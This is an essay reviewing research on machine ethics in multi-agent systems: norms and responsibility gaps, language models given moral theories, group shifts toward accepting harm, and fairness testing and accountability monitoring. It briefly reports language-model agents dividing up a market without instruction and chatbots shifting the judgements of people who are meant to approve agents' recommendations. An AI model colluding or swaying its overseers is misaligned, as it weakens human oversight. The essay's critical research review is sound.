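Punishment also deters agents from breaking rules when they should. Chopra and Singh describe a nurse, Don, who is not allowed to give a controlled drug without a prescription, and whose patient is about to die. They distinguish accountability from blame. If Don gives the drug, he has to explain himself, but he may well deserve praise. If the hospital fined him instead, the norm would in effect become "don't do this unless you pay", and he would owe nobody an explanation.

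### Three factories and a river

In *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, Shi and Naumov (2025) study how to prevent cases where everyone obeys the rules, serious harm occurs, and nobody is responsible. In their example, three factories each have to dump waste into a river once every three days. The river can absorb waste from two factories in a day, but if all three dump on the same day, the fish die.

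With no law, no factory could have guaranteed the fish's survival, because whichever day it picked, the other two might have picked the same one. Shi and Naumov call this a responsibility gap. On their account, an agent is *legally* responsible for a harm if it broke the law. When nobody broke the law, an agent is *counterfactually* responsible if it had a lawful option that would have prevented the harm whatever the others lawfully did.

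Now suppose the law only bans factory A from dumping on day 1. Factories B and C can then each keep the fish alive by choosing day 1. If all three dump on day 2, B and C are responsible, so this one ban closes the gap.

| Law | Lawful combinations of days | Combinations that kill the fish | Who is responsible if that happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 27 | 3 | Nobody |
| A may not use day 1 | 18 | 2 | B and C |
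| Also, B may not use day 2 | 12 | 1 | A, B and C |
| Also, C may not use day 3 | 8 | 0 | |
| Each factory has one fixed day | 1 | 0 | |

Shi and Naumov call the last two laws *useful*, because the fish can't die if everyone obeys. The two laws above them are only *gap-free*, but a gap-free law leaves the factories more freedom to negotiate a plan that suits them, and if the talks fail, at least one factory can still save the fish on its own.

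That doesn't protect the fish if that factory fails to act. If the harm is irreversible, a useful law seems clearly better, and here it takes only two more bans than the smallest gap-free law. A gap-free law makes more sense where the harm can be repaired and someone has to pay for the repair.

The smallest law isn't always the fairest either. With one ban, A isn't responsible because it had no safe day of its own, even though it dumped on the same day as the others. Banning B from day 2 gives A a safe day as well, so all three share the responsibility. (Shi and Naumov mention only C's safe day under this law, but by their definition A and B each have one too.) The definition also leaves out what the agents believed. If C had promised B to dump on day 1, most people would blame B less.

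Finding the smallest useful or gap-free law is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For a useful law, the task means finding the smallest set of actions that includes at least one from every forbidden outcome. One fast method may ban up to ten times as many actions as necessary when there are ten agents, and Shi and Naumov show that no fast method is likely to have a much better guarantee.

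Some coordination problems can't be solved by a law that treats every agent alike. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails, and the outcome is bad if they match. A law that applies equally to both would have to ban both heads and tails, leaving neither agent a permitted choice. Traffic lights solve the same problem by stopping traffic on one road while traffic on the other moves.

### Rules compared with judgement

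Norms make agents more predictable to people and to each other. B knows that day 1 is safe only because the law keeps A away from it. If A had a conscience and a free choice of days, B would have to guess what A's conscience would recommend. Agents that learn how to behave are also hard to predict, since, as Alcaraz notes, nobody can guarantee exactly what they have learned. But even a readable rule can have unexpected results, as in the case of the smart home that would not evacuate its residents.

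Individual reasoning *adapts* faster. The driver goes round the parked car at once, whereas people have to notice a problem and agree on a solution before they change the rules. But a rule change applies to every agent, including those that would never have worked it out for themselves. Norms can also change without anyone deciding that they should, as in societies of learning agents like RAWL·E. Serramia and colleagues concede that their method is less useful there, because it can only measure how well the emerging norms fit the values.

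Norms help with *accountability* by giving people a standard to point to. Chopra and Singh discuss a finance company whose algorithm denies mortgages to creditworthy black applicants, although it doesn't use race as a criterion. The regulator calls the company to account and finds that it broke no rule, wasn't negligent and couldn't have foreseen the result. The company isn't to blame, but it did have to answer for what happened. The regulator can then tighten the rule against discrimination and require lenders to report their outcomes every quarter. After that, a company that keeps using such an algorithm risks breaking the rule.

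Agents that use their own judgement can help improve the rules too. Chopra and Singh point out that if breaking a norm turns out to serve the values behind it, people can make the new behaviour the norm. If nurses often have good reason to do what Don did, the hospital can add an exception for emergencies so that they don't have to break a rule to save a patient.

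## Language-model agents that are given a moral theory in words

The berry agents needed a formula for well-being and a test for maximin before they could act on the principle. The designer of a language-model agent can write "help whoever is worst off" in its instructions without either. The model will usually do something sensible, because it has learned from a large amount of text how people use those words. It can also handle stakeholders and harms that the designer never thought of.

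The drawback is that nobody has settled what words like "worst off" mean. Ana, Ben, Cho and Dev were each the worst off by a different measure. A formula applies the same measure every time, even if it is a bad one, whereas a model might help Cho today because her bag is empty and Ana tomorrow because somebody mentioned she was gloomy. The designer can define "worst off" in the instructions, but giving the theory in words was supposed to make that unnecessary.

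Unlike a berry agent, a language model can also state moral judgements, but it may not act on them. Most experiments test either how models judge a case or how they act in one, and results from one kind of test don't necessarily apply to the other.

### One stance in three wordings

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models contradict themselves when the questions keep to one moral stance. In one of their four scenarios, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. They wrote nine prompts for each scenario, three each in the spirit of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They gave these 36 prompts to three small models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and translated the answers into logical formulas with the help of Google's Gemini. Then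 they compared each model's answers in pairs, within the same scenario and stance.

| Stance | Conflicting pairs of answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 of 36 | 25% |
| Utilitarianism | 7 of 36 | 19% |
| Virtue ethics | 3 of 36 | 8% |

The paper's averages for the last two, 22% and about 14%, don't match its figures for the individual models. The headline figure of 78% comes from the dementia scenario under deontology, where seven of nine pairs conflicted.

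Some of these conflicts are hard to blame on the models. In one deontological prompt, the objection is that lying to your mother violates the duty to tell the truth. In another, it is that telling her the truth puts a rule above your duty to protect her. Kantians and other deontologists disagree about such cases, and the prompts never name a theory for the model to follow. The researchers also counted as conflicting two answers that most readers would call the same. One makes the right choice depend on motives and consequences, and the other makes it depend on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. But a low rate of conflict needn't mean that a model has firm principles, because an answer that commits to nothing is difficult to contradict.

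Wording can also determine whether a model answers at all. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, was more utilitarian about trolley problems than GPT-4o, which doesn't. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with several wordings. GPT-4o had looked less utilitarian because the question "Should I…?" triggered refusals to give advice, rather than objections to diverting the trolley. With wordings such as "Is it morally permissible…?", all four models in the new test gave mostly utilitarian answers. Reasoning models did tend to be more utilitarian about pushing a man off a footbridge, but they often refused to answer or gave non-utilitarian answers. A designer who checks an instruction with a single question may therefore mistake an effect of the question's wording for the model's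 moral position.

### Changing theories halfway

A model can also change its moral approach within one answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 reason about everyday moral questions in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five theories according to how much the step relied on each: deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics, Scanlon's contractualism, and contractarianism, which bases morality on bargains between self-interested people. The theory with the most points changed from one step to the next in 55% to 58% of cases, depending on the model, and only 16% to 18% of answers kept the same top theory throughout.

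These figures probably exaggerate how much the models switch between theories. The instructions for the third step were to evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives. The leading theory also typically had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change in the scoring could count as a change of theory. A moral parliament also draws on several theories, so doing so isn't a fault in itself, but a parliament gives each theory a fixed share of the seats.

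Huang and colleagues also tried telling models to keep to one theory. They ran six OpenAI models on 100 scenarios, with and without the four steps, and measured how often the models gave the answer that the benchmark counts as correct:

| | Free to combine theories | Told to use one theory |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in four steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

They conclude that combining theories improves moral reasoning, provided the model reasons in steps. But the benchmarks' answers largely reflect ordinary moral opinion. A model that applies act utilitarianism perfectly will be marked wrong wherever utilitarianism departs from that opinion, so the drop from 60.8% to 53.4% may be partly due to the models following their instructions. The result is therefore useful to a designer who wants an agent with conventional judgement, but of very little use to one who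 wants a utilitarian agent.

Changing theories may make a model easier to talk out of its judgement. When the researchers argued with the models, the models gave way, at least in part, in 88% of attempts if their answer had moved between theories, compared with 68% if it had kept to one. The difference was largest when the argument appealed to consequences (80% against 40%). An appeal to authority worked nearly every time for both kinds of answer. There were only 20 answers of each kind, so the exact figures don't mean much.

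### Groups that accept more harm

Testing one copy of a model doesn't show how several copies will judge after talking to each other. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared solo and group judgments in six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Working alone, a model read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated how acceptable the decision was from 1 to 7. In groups, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds to try to reach a consensus, and then each gave a private rating. The researchers ran every trial three times. They didn't give the models a moral theory.

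Models in groups were more willing than models on their own to accept harming one person to benefit many. The overall shift was 0.31 on the logit scale, so the odds of a rating above any given point rose by a factor of about 1.4. The shift came from *personal* dilemmas, in which someone harms another person directly, for example by pushing him. It was 0.59 in these dilemmas, a factor of about 1.8. If a model on its own had a 30% chance of rating such an act above the midpoint, a member of a group would have a chance of about 44%. Ratings did not change significantly in *impersonal* dilemmas, such as those about pulling a switch.

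Pairs and groups of three didn't differ significantly. All six models shifted, with effects ranging from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3. The effect for GPT-4.1 was significant only in groups of three.

In one discussion in the paper, the agents consider a parent in wartime who must hand over one of two children for fatal experiments or lose both. Their first six ratings are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Each agent praises the other's last message, adds a consideration on the same side, and raises its rating until they agree. But the model working alone answered only once, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of talking to others from that of thinking for longer. Having a single model reconsider its own answer six times would help separate them.

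People also become more utilitarian in groups, but apparently for a different reason. Psychologists distinguish three possible causes: caring more about consequences, caring less about moral norms, and being less reluctant to act. A 2025 study of human groups found that only concern for consequences had changed. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the models differ from people and from each other. GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting of decisions only when breaking a norm would bring the best result. QwQ groups favoured the best result whether or not achieving it broke a norm. Llama 3.3 groups became more accepting even of some decisions with the worst results.

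These explanations are much less certain than the shift itself. According to the text, groups became significantly more impartial, meaning equally concerned for everyone. But in the accompanying table, impartiality falls in five of the six models and willingness to cause harm rises in five. If the table is right, the groups became more willing to accept the sacrifices that utilitarians defend, but less impartial, although impartiality is supposed to justify those sacrifices. The paper also describes one category of dilemma inconsistently, first as cases where acting brings the best outcome and later as cases where it brings the worst.

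No direct replication on newer models appears to have been published by December 2026. The models in this study only rated decisions in stories, so the results can't show whether groups would also cause more harm.

### Ethical instructions for ten agents

In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) gave ethical instructions to groups of agents. In each simulation, ten agents talked for 16 turns while a scripted facilitator moved from harmless topics to sexual pressure, shaming and threats of exclusion. Each agent could speak to everyone, whisper to one other agent, or write a private monologue. Some groups received no ethical instruction, some a short list of rules, some the same rules with reasons, and some a description of themselves as capable of ethical reflection, in the manner of virtue ethics. Fukui analysed more than 600 simulations with four models, in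 Japanese and English.

The main measure was an index of "dissociation", meant to detect agents that think ethically in private while going along with the group in public. It rises with the share of private monologue and with protective language, and falls with sexual language. With Llama 3.3 in Japanese, short rules raised the index by 0.80 standard deviations over no instruction, and adding reasons to the rules lowered it by 0.68. The virtue description raised it by 0.63. If this held generally, rules without reasons would be a risky way to instruct a group.

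The result didn't hold for the other three models, or for Llama in English. Fukui calls the Japanese result a replication, but the Llama simulations came from the earlier study that had suggested the hypotheses. Every agent, including those given "no instruction", also received extensive general alignment instructions, so the experiment tested the effect of adding an ethical instruction to those.

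The vocabulary results are more useful for monitoring such agents. GPT-4o mini repeated the words of its instructions more faithfully than any other model in nearly every condition. It also used the fewest phrases that Fukui counts as signs of deliberation, such as "from her perspective" or "another option would be". Across 24 combinations of model, instruction and language, repeating the instructions did not correlate significantly with using these phrases. Counting phrases is a crude measure of deliberation and favours models that write at length. Still, an agent's use of the words in its instructions is poor evidence that it is reasoning with them.

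### When acting well costs something

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) measured the actions of nine models, rather than their opinions, in repeated two-player games where the moral choice lowers the agent's payoff. In one story, the agent runs an AI company and must decide each month whether to train its model on data that violates users' privacy. If there are 100 new users and both companies respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both do, the scandal leaves them with 30 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which respecting privacy is the cooperative choice. Other stories concern honest reporting to a business partner and a cleaning product that harms the environment.

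The prompts don't give the agent a moral principle or an explicit goal, so the model has to recognise the moral issue and decide whether to act on it. The researchers compared these stories with neutral versions of the same games:

| Model | Cooperative choices, neutral version | Moral choices, moral version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
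| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

In games that allow partial contributions, the percentages include the share contributed. The moral setting changed the behaviour of all nine models, but none acted morally throughout. Every model did worse when low earnings could end the game early. For the two models that the researchers checked, three paraphrases of each prompt changed the moral score by an average of only 1.8 percentage points.

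The score treats every refusal to cooperate as immoral, which is debatable when a business partner has been cheating for months. This treatment is more reasonable in the privacy story, because a competitor's misconduct doesn't justify violating your own users' privacy. Yet most models behaved best towards the business partner and worst towards the users. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models cooperated more in the business story because the players were partners rather than competitors. If so, the models were responding more to their relationship with the other player than to who would be harmed.

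A high score might not reflect moral reasoning either, because an agent that contributes out of habit will look like a utilitarian until contributing stops doing any good. *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, a study from October 2026, used a game in which a group suffers a loss unless its members contribute enough. It reports that no model stopped contributing altogether, even when its scripted partners' behaviour made every contribution a loss, and that two models went on contributing after the outcome was settled. Tennant and colleagues' fine-tuned model similarly kept cooperating where that lowered the total.

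### Voting to remove a member

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, recorded each agent's moral opinion and vote on the same ballot. Five agents share a fishery, and each needs seven units of fish per round. They discuss laws, write them as short computer programs and vote on them, and the laws that pass take effect. In the harshest version, the lake can eventually sustain a catch of only 28 units per round, enough for four agents but not five. The eight models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, are newer than those in Keshmirian's study.

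To isolate the effect of wording, Rehm also asked the models to vote on one fixed law that would remove a named agent, with or without a short note in the prompt. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time without a note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note about acting in their own interest. The ballot also asked whether the law raised an ethical concern. Agents answered yes on more than 90% of ballots in each of the 12 conditions, so their stated concern was almost useless for predicting their votes.

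The notes did more than make agents more or less utilitarian. Averaged over all levels of scarcity, the appeal to duty raised support for an agent's own removal by about 36 percentage points but support for removing another agent by only 6. A utilitarian would treat the two alike if the consequences were the same. A note that removal required evidence and a prior warning cut support for removing another agent by 28 points, compared with only 10 for a note that the removed agent would die.

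In another test, agents approved a removal 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the removal was delayed to a later round and the preview showed no victim. Two-thirds of the explanations for votes on the delayed version mentioned the removal, so the agents hadn't overlooked it. For two models, every agent that mentioned the removal voted in favour, whereas GPT-5.4 Nano mentioned it 95% of the time and never voted in favour.

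During the games, agents often proposed laws that would remove a named member but passed only 1.6% of them. The groups in Keshmirian's study, by contrast, became more accepting of sacrifice as they talked. Voters in the games could themselves be sacrificed, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because in the harshest version even agents whom the law would spare supported it only 18% of the time. The two results are compatible, since Rehm didn't compare votes before and after discussion. Still, together they make it risky to predict how a group will vote from how it rates a decision in a story.

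### People who talk to a moral chatbot

Talking to a model can change the moral judgement of a person who approves or rejects agents' recommendations. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue as a deontologist and another as a utilitarian. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

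In half the dilemmas a harmful act brings the best overall result, and in the other half it doesn't. This makes it possible to estimate two inclinations separately. If a person rejects a share C of the harmful acts that aren't worth it and a share I of those that are, the standard formulas are

U = C − I and D = I / (1 − U),

where U is the utilitarian inclination and D the deontological one. Someone who rejects nine out of ten acts of the first kind and five out of ten of the second has U = 0.4 and D = 0.83. A person can therefore score high on both, and a chatbot can raise one without lowering the other.

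The deontological chatbot raised D and left U about the same, and the utilitarian chatbot did the reverse. The two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in D and 0.98 in U right after the conversations, and by 0.53 and 0.73 two weeks later. The researchers take the lasting difference as a sign that participants had internalised the arguments, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered some of their answers.

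The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group with no chatbot and asked everyone about 11 policies that the chatbots hadn't discussed. The deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclination, which reduced their stated willingness to vote for each of the 11. These included abortion rights, gun restrictions, compulsory military service and mandatory vaccination, so the effect wasn't a move to the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues think that deontological reasoning makes people wary of actively bringing about a policy that might violate a moral value. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy, perhaps because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what they will be.

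The policy results estimate how much influence passed through the measured inclinations, and these estimates depend on a statistical model as well as on random assignment. They also concern only what people say they would vote for. The experiment did not test whether people act differently after talking to a chatbot, and behaviour is also untested for the models that only rated stories.

Even a change in stated judgement matters when a person's approval is meant to be a safeguard. Suppose a hospital's agents recommend treatments on utilitarian grounds, and the doctor who must approve them discusses each case with the same model the agents run on. Her agreement is then weaker evidence that the recommendations are right, because the model may have influenced it. She could guard against this by writing down her own judgement before consulting the model.

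## How the moral performance of a system is measured

Suppose an assessor has a complete log of what happened in a berry garden over a year and wants to know whether the system treated people fairly. The assessor has to decide whose situation counts, over what period, by what measure, compared with what, and how good the result has to be. The designer will have answered some of these questions already, but the assessor shouldn't simply copy the answers, because an assessor who uses the designer's list of stakeholders will miss anyone the designer forgot, such as the hungry woman next door.

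### Equal over the year, unequal every day

The period over which two systems are measured can reverse which one is judged better. In the first of two invented gardens, four gardeners take turns getting all 12 of the day's berries. In the second, Ana gets 4 berries every day, Ben and Cho get 3 each, and Dev gets 2.

| | First garden | Second garden |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (Ana, Ben, Cho, Dev) | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 3, 2 |
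| Day 2 | 0, 12, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 3, 2 |
| Gini index for any one day | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Total after 364 days | 1,092 each | 1,456, 1,092, 1,092, 728 |
| Gini index for the whole period | 0 | 0.125 |

The first garden is perfectly equal over the year, but on any given day it is six times as unequal as the second. Which figure matters depends on how long people can wait between harvests. If berries keep for a week, everyone in the first garden can live off their last harvest, but if berries rot overnight, everyone there goes hungry three days out of four.

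The average of the daily figures doesn't show whether the same person always comes last. In the second garden, Dev always does. If the four took turns getting 2 berries, the daily figure would still be 0.125, but Dev would have much less reason to complain.

The assessor also needs something to compare the result with. The second garden looks good compared with a garden of hoarders, but less good compared with an equal split, which was possible every day. The threshold can apply to the average or to each case. For grave harms it should apply to each case, because a good average does not help someone who starves. It is safer to set the threshold before seeing the results, when nobody knows which systems will fail it.

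### Scoring agents on what they were trained to do

RAWL·E agents raised the lowest well-being in their group, which is what they were rewarded for. This is useful evidence that the training worked, because agents don't always learn the principle in their reward. But it doesn't show that the system is ethical, since agents trained to hoard would do just as well on a measure of hoarding.

Reporting several measures helps only if a system can do well on one and badly on another. Raising the lowest score while the others stay the same also lowers the Gini index, so a fall in that index partly repeats the first result. Total well-being is a better check, because the agents could have raised the minimum while lowering the total. A measure that could reveal a specific failing would be better still, such as how a newcomer fares, or how an agent fares if it can never throw anything back. Even these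 measures stop being independent if the designer trains fifty versions and keeps the one that scores best on them.

Comparing maximin agents with agents that follow rival principles would show whether maximin in particular raised the minimum. If agents with a utilitarian bonus raise it just as much, any encouragement to share may produce the same improvement.

The population also matters. All four RAWL·E agents have the same reward and can see how well off everyone is. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that a group's behaviour can't be reliably inferred from its individual members. They cite experiments in which groups of individually unbiased agents developed strong collective biases, and others in which language-model agents divided up a market without being told to collude. Similarly, language models are more accepting of harm when they discuss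 a dilemma together. Lee and colleagues reserve the word "society" for large populations of autonomous agents that have their own objectives, live under shared rules and interact over time, and they think no existing system fully qualifies.

An assessor could move the berry garden in that direction by adding agents that only look after themselves, to see whether the helpful ones survive. Hiding some agents' health and berries would test whether help still reaches agents whose need isn't visible. A larger group would test the reward itself, because ties for last place may be more common among a hundred agents than among four. When two agents are tied for last, feeding one of them doesn't raise the minimum, so the helper earns no bonus.

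The assessor should also ask the people the agents act for. No index captures what Dev may think about getting 2 berries every day. His answer isn't decisive either, since people get used to bad treatment, but it doesn't depend on the designer's choice of measure.

### Searching for unfair runs

A team that shares well on average may still treat one member badly in an unusual situation, and ordinary testing may never reach that situation. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, describe a program that goes looking for such cases in teams that have finished training. It scores each run with Jain's fairness index,

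J = (Σxᵢ)² / (N × Σxᵢ²),

where xᵢ is agent i's total reward and N is the number of agents. J is 1 when all the rewards are equal and 1/N when one agent gets everything. A run counts as a failure if J is no higher than a threshold.

The search works rather like selective breeding:

1. The program runs the team many times to build up a pool of candidates.
2. It keeps the most promising ones. These are runs that a trained classifier predicts to be unfair, or in which the agents were nearly indifferent between actions, so that a small disturbance could change what they do.
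3. It makes variants. One method goes back to a moment in a recorded run, slightly changes the agents' positions and speeds, and lets the team carry on from there. Another joins the start of one run to the end of a second at a point where the team was in an equivalent situation.
4. It selects the best of the old and new runs and repeats the process for three generations, then starts again with a fresh pool, for three rounds in all.

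Wang and Xie tested teams of three agents on three tasks: covering landmarks, foraging for food and chasing prey. In some teams each agent had learned separately, and in others they had learned jointly. GMT, which generates unusual starting positions, was the best of the three earlier search methods they tried. The table gives the average number of failures over ten repetitions:

| Task and training | Random testing | GMT | FairTest |
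|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, separate | 84 | 546 | 1,127 |
| Landmarks, joint | 96 | 736 | 1,055 |
| Foraging, separate | 4,702 | 6,576 | 20,592 |
| Foraging, joint | 4,707 | 6,369 | 19,403 |
| Chase, separate | 883 | 499 | 4,523 |
| Chase, joint | 433 | 273 | 1,931 |

On average, FairTest found 221% more failures than the strongest alternative. Every method was reported to have a budget of 18,000 runs, but FairTest found more failures than that in the foraging task, and a run can fail only once, so it must have exceeded the budget. Its three starting pools of 7,500 runs alone total 22,500, so the comparison is not fully equal. Still, a version without the filter in step 2, which Wang and Xie say ran the same number of episodes as the full version, found only 1,046 failures in the chase with separate training. Most of FairTest's advantage in that task therefore seems to come from choosing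 the right runs to pursue.

A large number of failures may be the same failure repeated, so Wang and Xie also measured how much of the space of possible situations the failures covered. In the chase, FairTest's failures covered 82% to 89% of the space, and GMT's covered 34% to 42%. In foraging, and in the landmark task with joint training, GMT's failures were fewer but more spread out.

These counts don't estimate how often a team is unfair, because the program searches for failures. Random testing gives a better estimate. About 5% of the random runs failed in the chase with separate training, and about 26% in foraging. A designer repairing a system needs the search for failures, and someone deciding whether to use the system needs both kinds of test.

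The thresholds are harder to defend as moral standards. Wang and Xie chose them by looking at random runs of the same trained teams and picking a level at which failures were clear but not too frequent. This is reasonable for comparing testing methods, but it means measuring each team partly against its own performance. In the landmark task and the chase, the threshold is 0.80, so a team whose agents receive rewards of 16, 10 and 4 passes with a score of 0.81, even though one agent gets four times as much as another.

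The index also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. In the chase, a predator's reward at each step is minus its distance from the prey. If the three predators finish with totals of −1, −1 and −10, J is 0.47, a clear failure. Giving each predator an extra 20 points for taking part would not change how they behave, but their totals would be 19, 19 and 10, and J would be 0.93.

Whether a low score is a moral failure depends on what the reward represents. A predator that lags behind the others hasn't obviously suffered an injustice. Wang and Xie give the example of a service robot that stands idle for a whole run, which wastes its capacity and lowers the quality of service. In that case the people waiting for service have the complaint, so the assessor should probably measure how long they wait.

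### Tracing a harmful norm to its source

FairTest examines a team before anyone relies on it. In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, Alqithami (2025) proposes software that watches a multi-agent system while it runs and tries to correct it. It keeps a log of who did what, and checks the log for a lasting rise in violations of norms that the designer has declared. For this it keeps a running total,

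Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − μ − δ),

where Zₜ is the latest measurement, μ is its usual level and δ is a small allowance for noise. Suppose agents usually take too much on 10% of steps, the allowance is another 10 points, and a new habit of hoarding raises the rate to 50%. The total then grows by about 0.3 per step, and an alarm set at 6 will go off after about 20 steps. If the agents had been hoarding from the beginning and the designer took μ from their behaviour, there would be no rise and no alarm.

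After an alarm, the program estimates which agents were responsible. It tests, for different groups of agents, whether the event would still have happened if only that group had been able to influence it. An agent's responsibility is the difference it makes on joining a group, averaged over the possible orders of joining. If two agents each put a fatal dose of poison on a bush, whichever joins first makes all the difference, so each gets half the responsibility. This improves on the "do no harm" test, which clears both agents. But it measures only each agent's share of the causation, and ignores what the agents knew or could have done instead.

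Finally, the program reduces the rewards of the most responsible agents or changes their policies directly, which Alqithami calls patching.

The framework was tested in 87,480 simulations of two games. In one, agents violate the norm by taking too much of a shared resource, and in the other by contributing too little to a common fund. There were 10, 50 or 100 agents, with full or partial observation. In some runs, 5% or 10% of the agents turned malicious at step 200 of 2,000. Compared with ordinary learning agents, the framework reduced violations in 96% of the 324 combinations of settings, by a median of 11.9%, and welfare hardly changed. It took a median of 71 steps to detect malicious agents. When 10% of agents were malicious, the agent it ranked as most responsible was one of them 97% of the time, excluding cases where it produced no score.

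The results for 50 agents sharing a resource, none of them malicious, are less flattering:

| | Share of violations | Welfare | Gini index of allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agents | 0.754 | 2.449 | 0.141 |
| With the framework | 0.626 | 2.475 | 0.156 |
| With a fixed cap | 0 | 2.600 | 0.103 |

Violations fell but remained very common, and inequality rose, as it did with 100 agents. A simple cap on what an agent can take did better on all three measures. Alqithami includes the cap as an ideal for comparison and points out that it doesn't identify anyone as responsible. But a violation in this game means taking more than a set amount, so anyone able to state the norm could have imposed the cap. The framework would be more useful for norms that no simple limit can enforce, such as a ban on collusion, but these games don't test such norms.

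Patching accounted for nearly all of the reduction in violations. With 50 agents, patching alone brought violations down to 0.627, while changing the rewards alone left them at 0.754, the same as with no intervention. The paper's conclusion nevertheless credits the changes in reward. The benefit was smaller in larger groups. With 500 agents, violations fell by only 1.5% when no agents were malicious and by 4.1% when 5% were.

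### What the person who decides needs to know

Someone who has to approve or oversee a system can't read 87,480 runs and will want a summary. A single score is the shortest summary, but it hides a moral judgement. In the table above, the framework cut the share of violations by 0.128 and raised the Gini index by 0.015. Leaving welfare aside, the framework will get the better combined score unless the assessor weights a point of inequality more than about 8.5 times as heavily as a point of violations. If the assessor reports both changes and that ratio, the decision-maker can see what the choice depends on.

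Alqithami gives the 0.626 a margin of 0.005, which covers only chance variation between runs of the same simulation. The figure could change by far more in a different game or under a different definition of a violation.

The layout of a question can change a language model's moral judgements. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about these models' moral judgements don't hold. A report that a model "approves" of an action should therefore include how often it still approves when the options are reordered or relabelled.

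People overseeing a running system also need to know how many alarms to expect. Alqithami's detector is meant to let the designer choose the rate of false alarms. Even a 1% rate produces about 20 false alarms in a run of 2,000 steps, which is enough for an operator to start ignoring alarms.

When an alarm does deserve attention, the operator can use a responsibility score, such as 0.6 for agent 17, to decide where to look. She also needs a reason, such as "Agent 17 took close to the maximum on 40 steps in a row while nine others got nothing", that she can check and weigh against any excuse. Alqithami suggests having a language model write such explanations and using the log to guard against invented ones. He also wants a person to be able to override the penalties, and auditors to check whether the scores fall unfairly on agents that can see less or have less computing power.

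### Dilemmas without agreed answers

A buyer might prefer a certificate that a system is ethical, like a car's safety rating. Researchers have often used moral dilemmas to assess this, but LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that dilemmas can't show whether a system is ethical.

A benchmark consists of a set of cases and a way of scoring the answers. In image recognition, answers can be scored against facts, such as whether a picture shows a cat. The best-known moral benchmark uses data from the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game that collected nearly 40 million answers about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Researchers can score a car by how closely its choices match those answers, but that score measures only agreement with the people who played.

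A more representative sample wouldn't solve the problem, because philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear answer. They vary the details of a case until people's intuitions change, then look for the difference that explains the change. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley case in a paper about abortion, and it was useful because readers had no settled opinions about trolleys. Such a case can show at most that if you have certain intuitions, a certain principle would explain them. LaCroix calls using a dilemma as an exam question a category mistake.

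Someone who denies moral facts could reply that only social acceptability is left to measure. LaCroix grants this but says it misses his point, which is that researchers often present agreement with a survey as if it were ethics itself. Describing the results accurately seems an easy way to fix part of this problem. A company can honestly advertise that its car's choices match those of 80% of respondents, as long as it doesn't call the car 80% ethical.

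LaCroix concedes in a footnote that if we had established that one moral theory was correct, we could use dilemmas to check whether a machine followed it. But a designer only has to choose a theory to use dilemmas this way. If a program is supposed to follow the doctrine of double effect, the footbridge case will show whether it forbids pushing the man, as the doctrine does, though not whether the doctrine is right.

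*Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) extends the criticism to every moral benchmark. An answer key presupposes that there are moral facts and that we know them, which philosophers dispute. LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a program can learn to recognise unicorns although unicorns don't exist, and reply that pictures of unicorns do exist, so there is something real to check the program against.

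This argument seems to prove too much. A model that recommends torturing a child for fun should fail any test of moral performance, and people who disagree about whether moral facts exist can agree on that. Evaluators can therefore use easy cases to disqualify a system, even if they can't use hard cases to rank it.

Their other argument, which doesn't depend on the nature of morality, is that test cases are unlikely to include rare situations with high stakes. A driverless car that meets an unfamiliar situation can kill someone, whereas a chess program can at worst lose the game. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as a guarantee, but it isn't a reason to abandon testing, since crash tests have the same limitation and are still useful.

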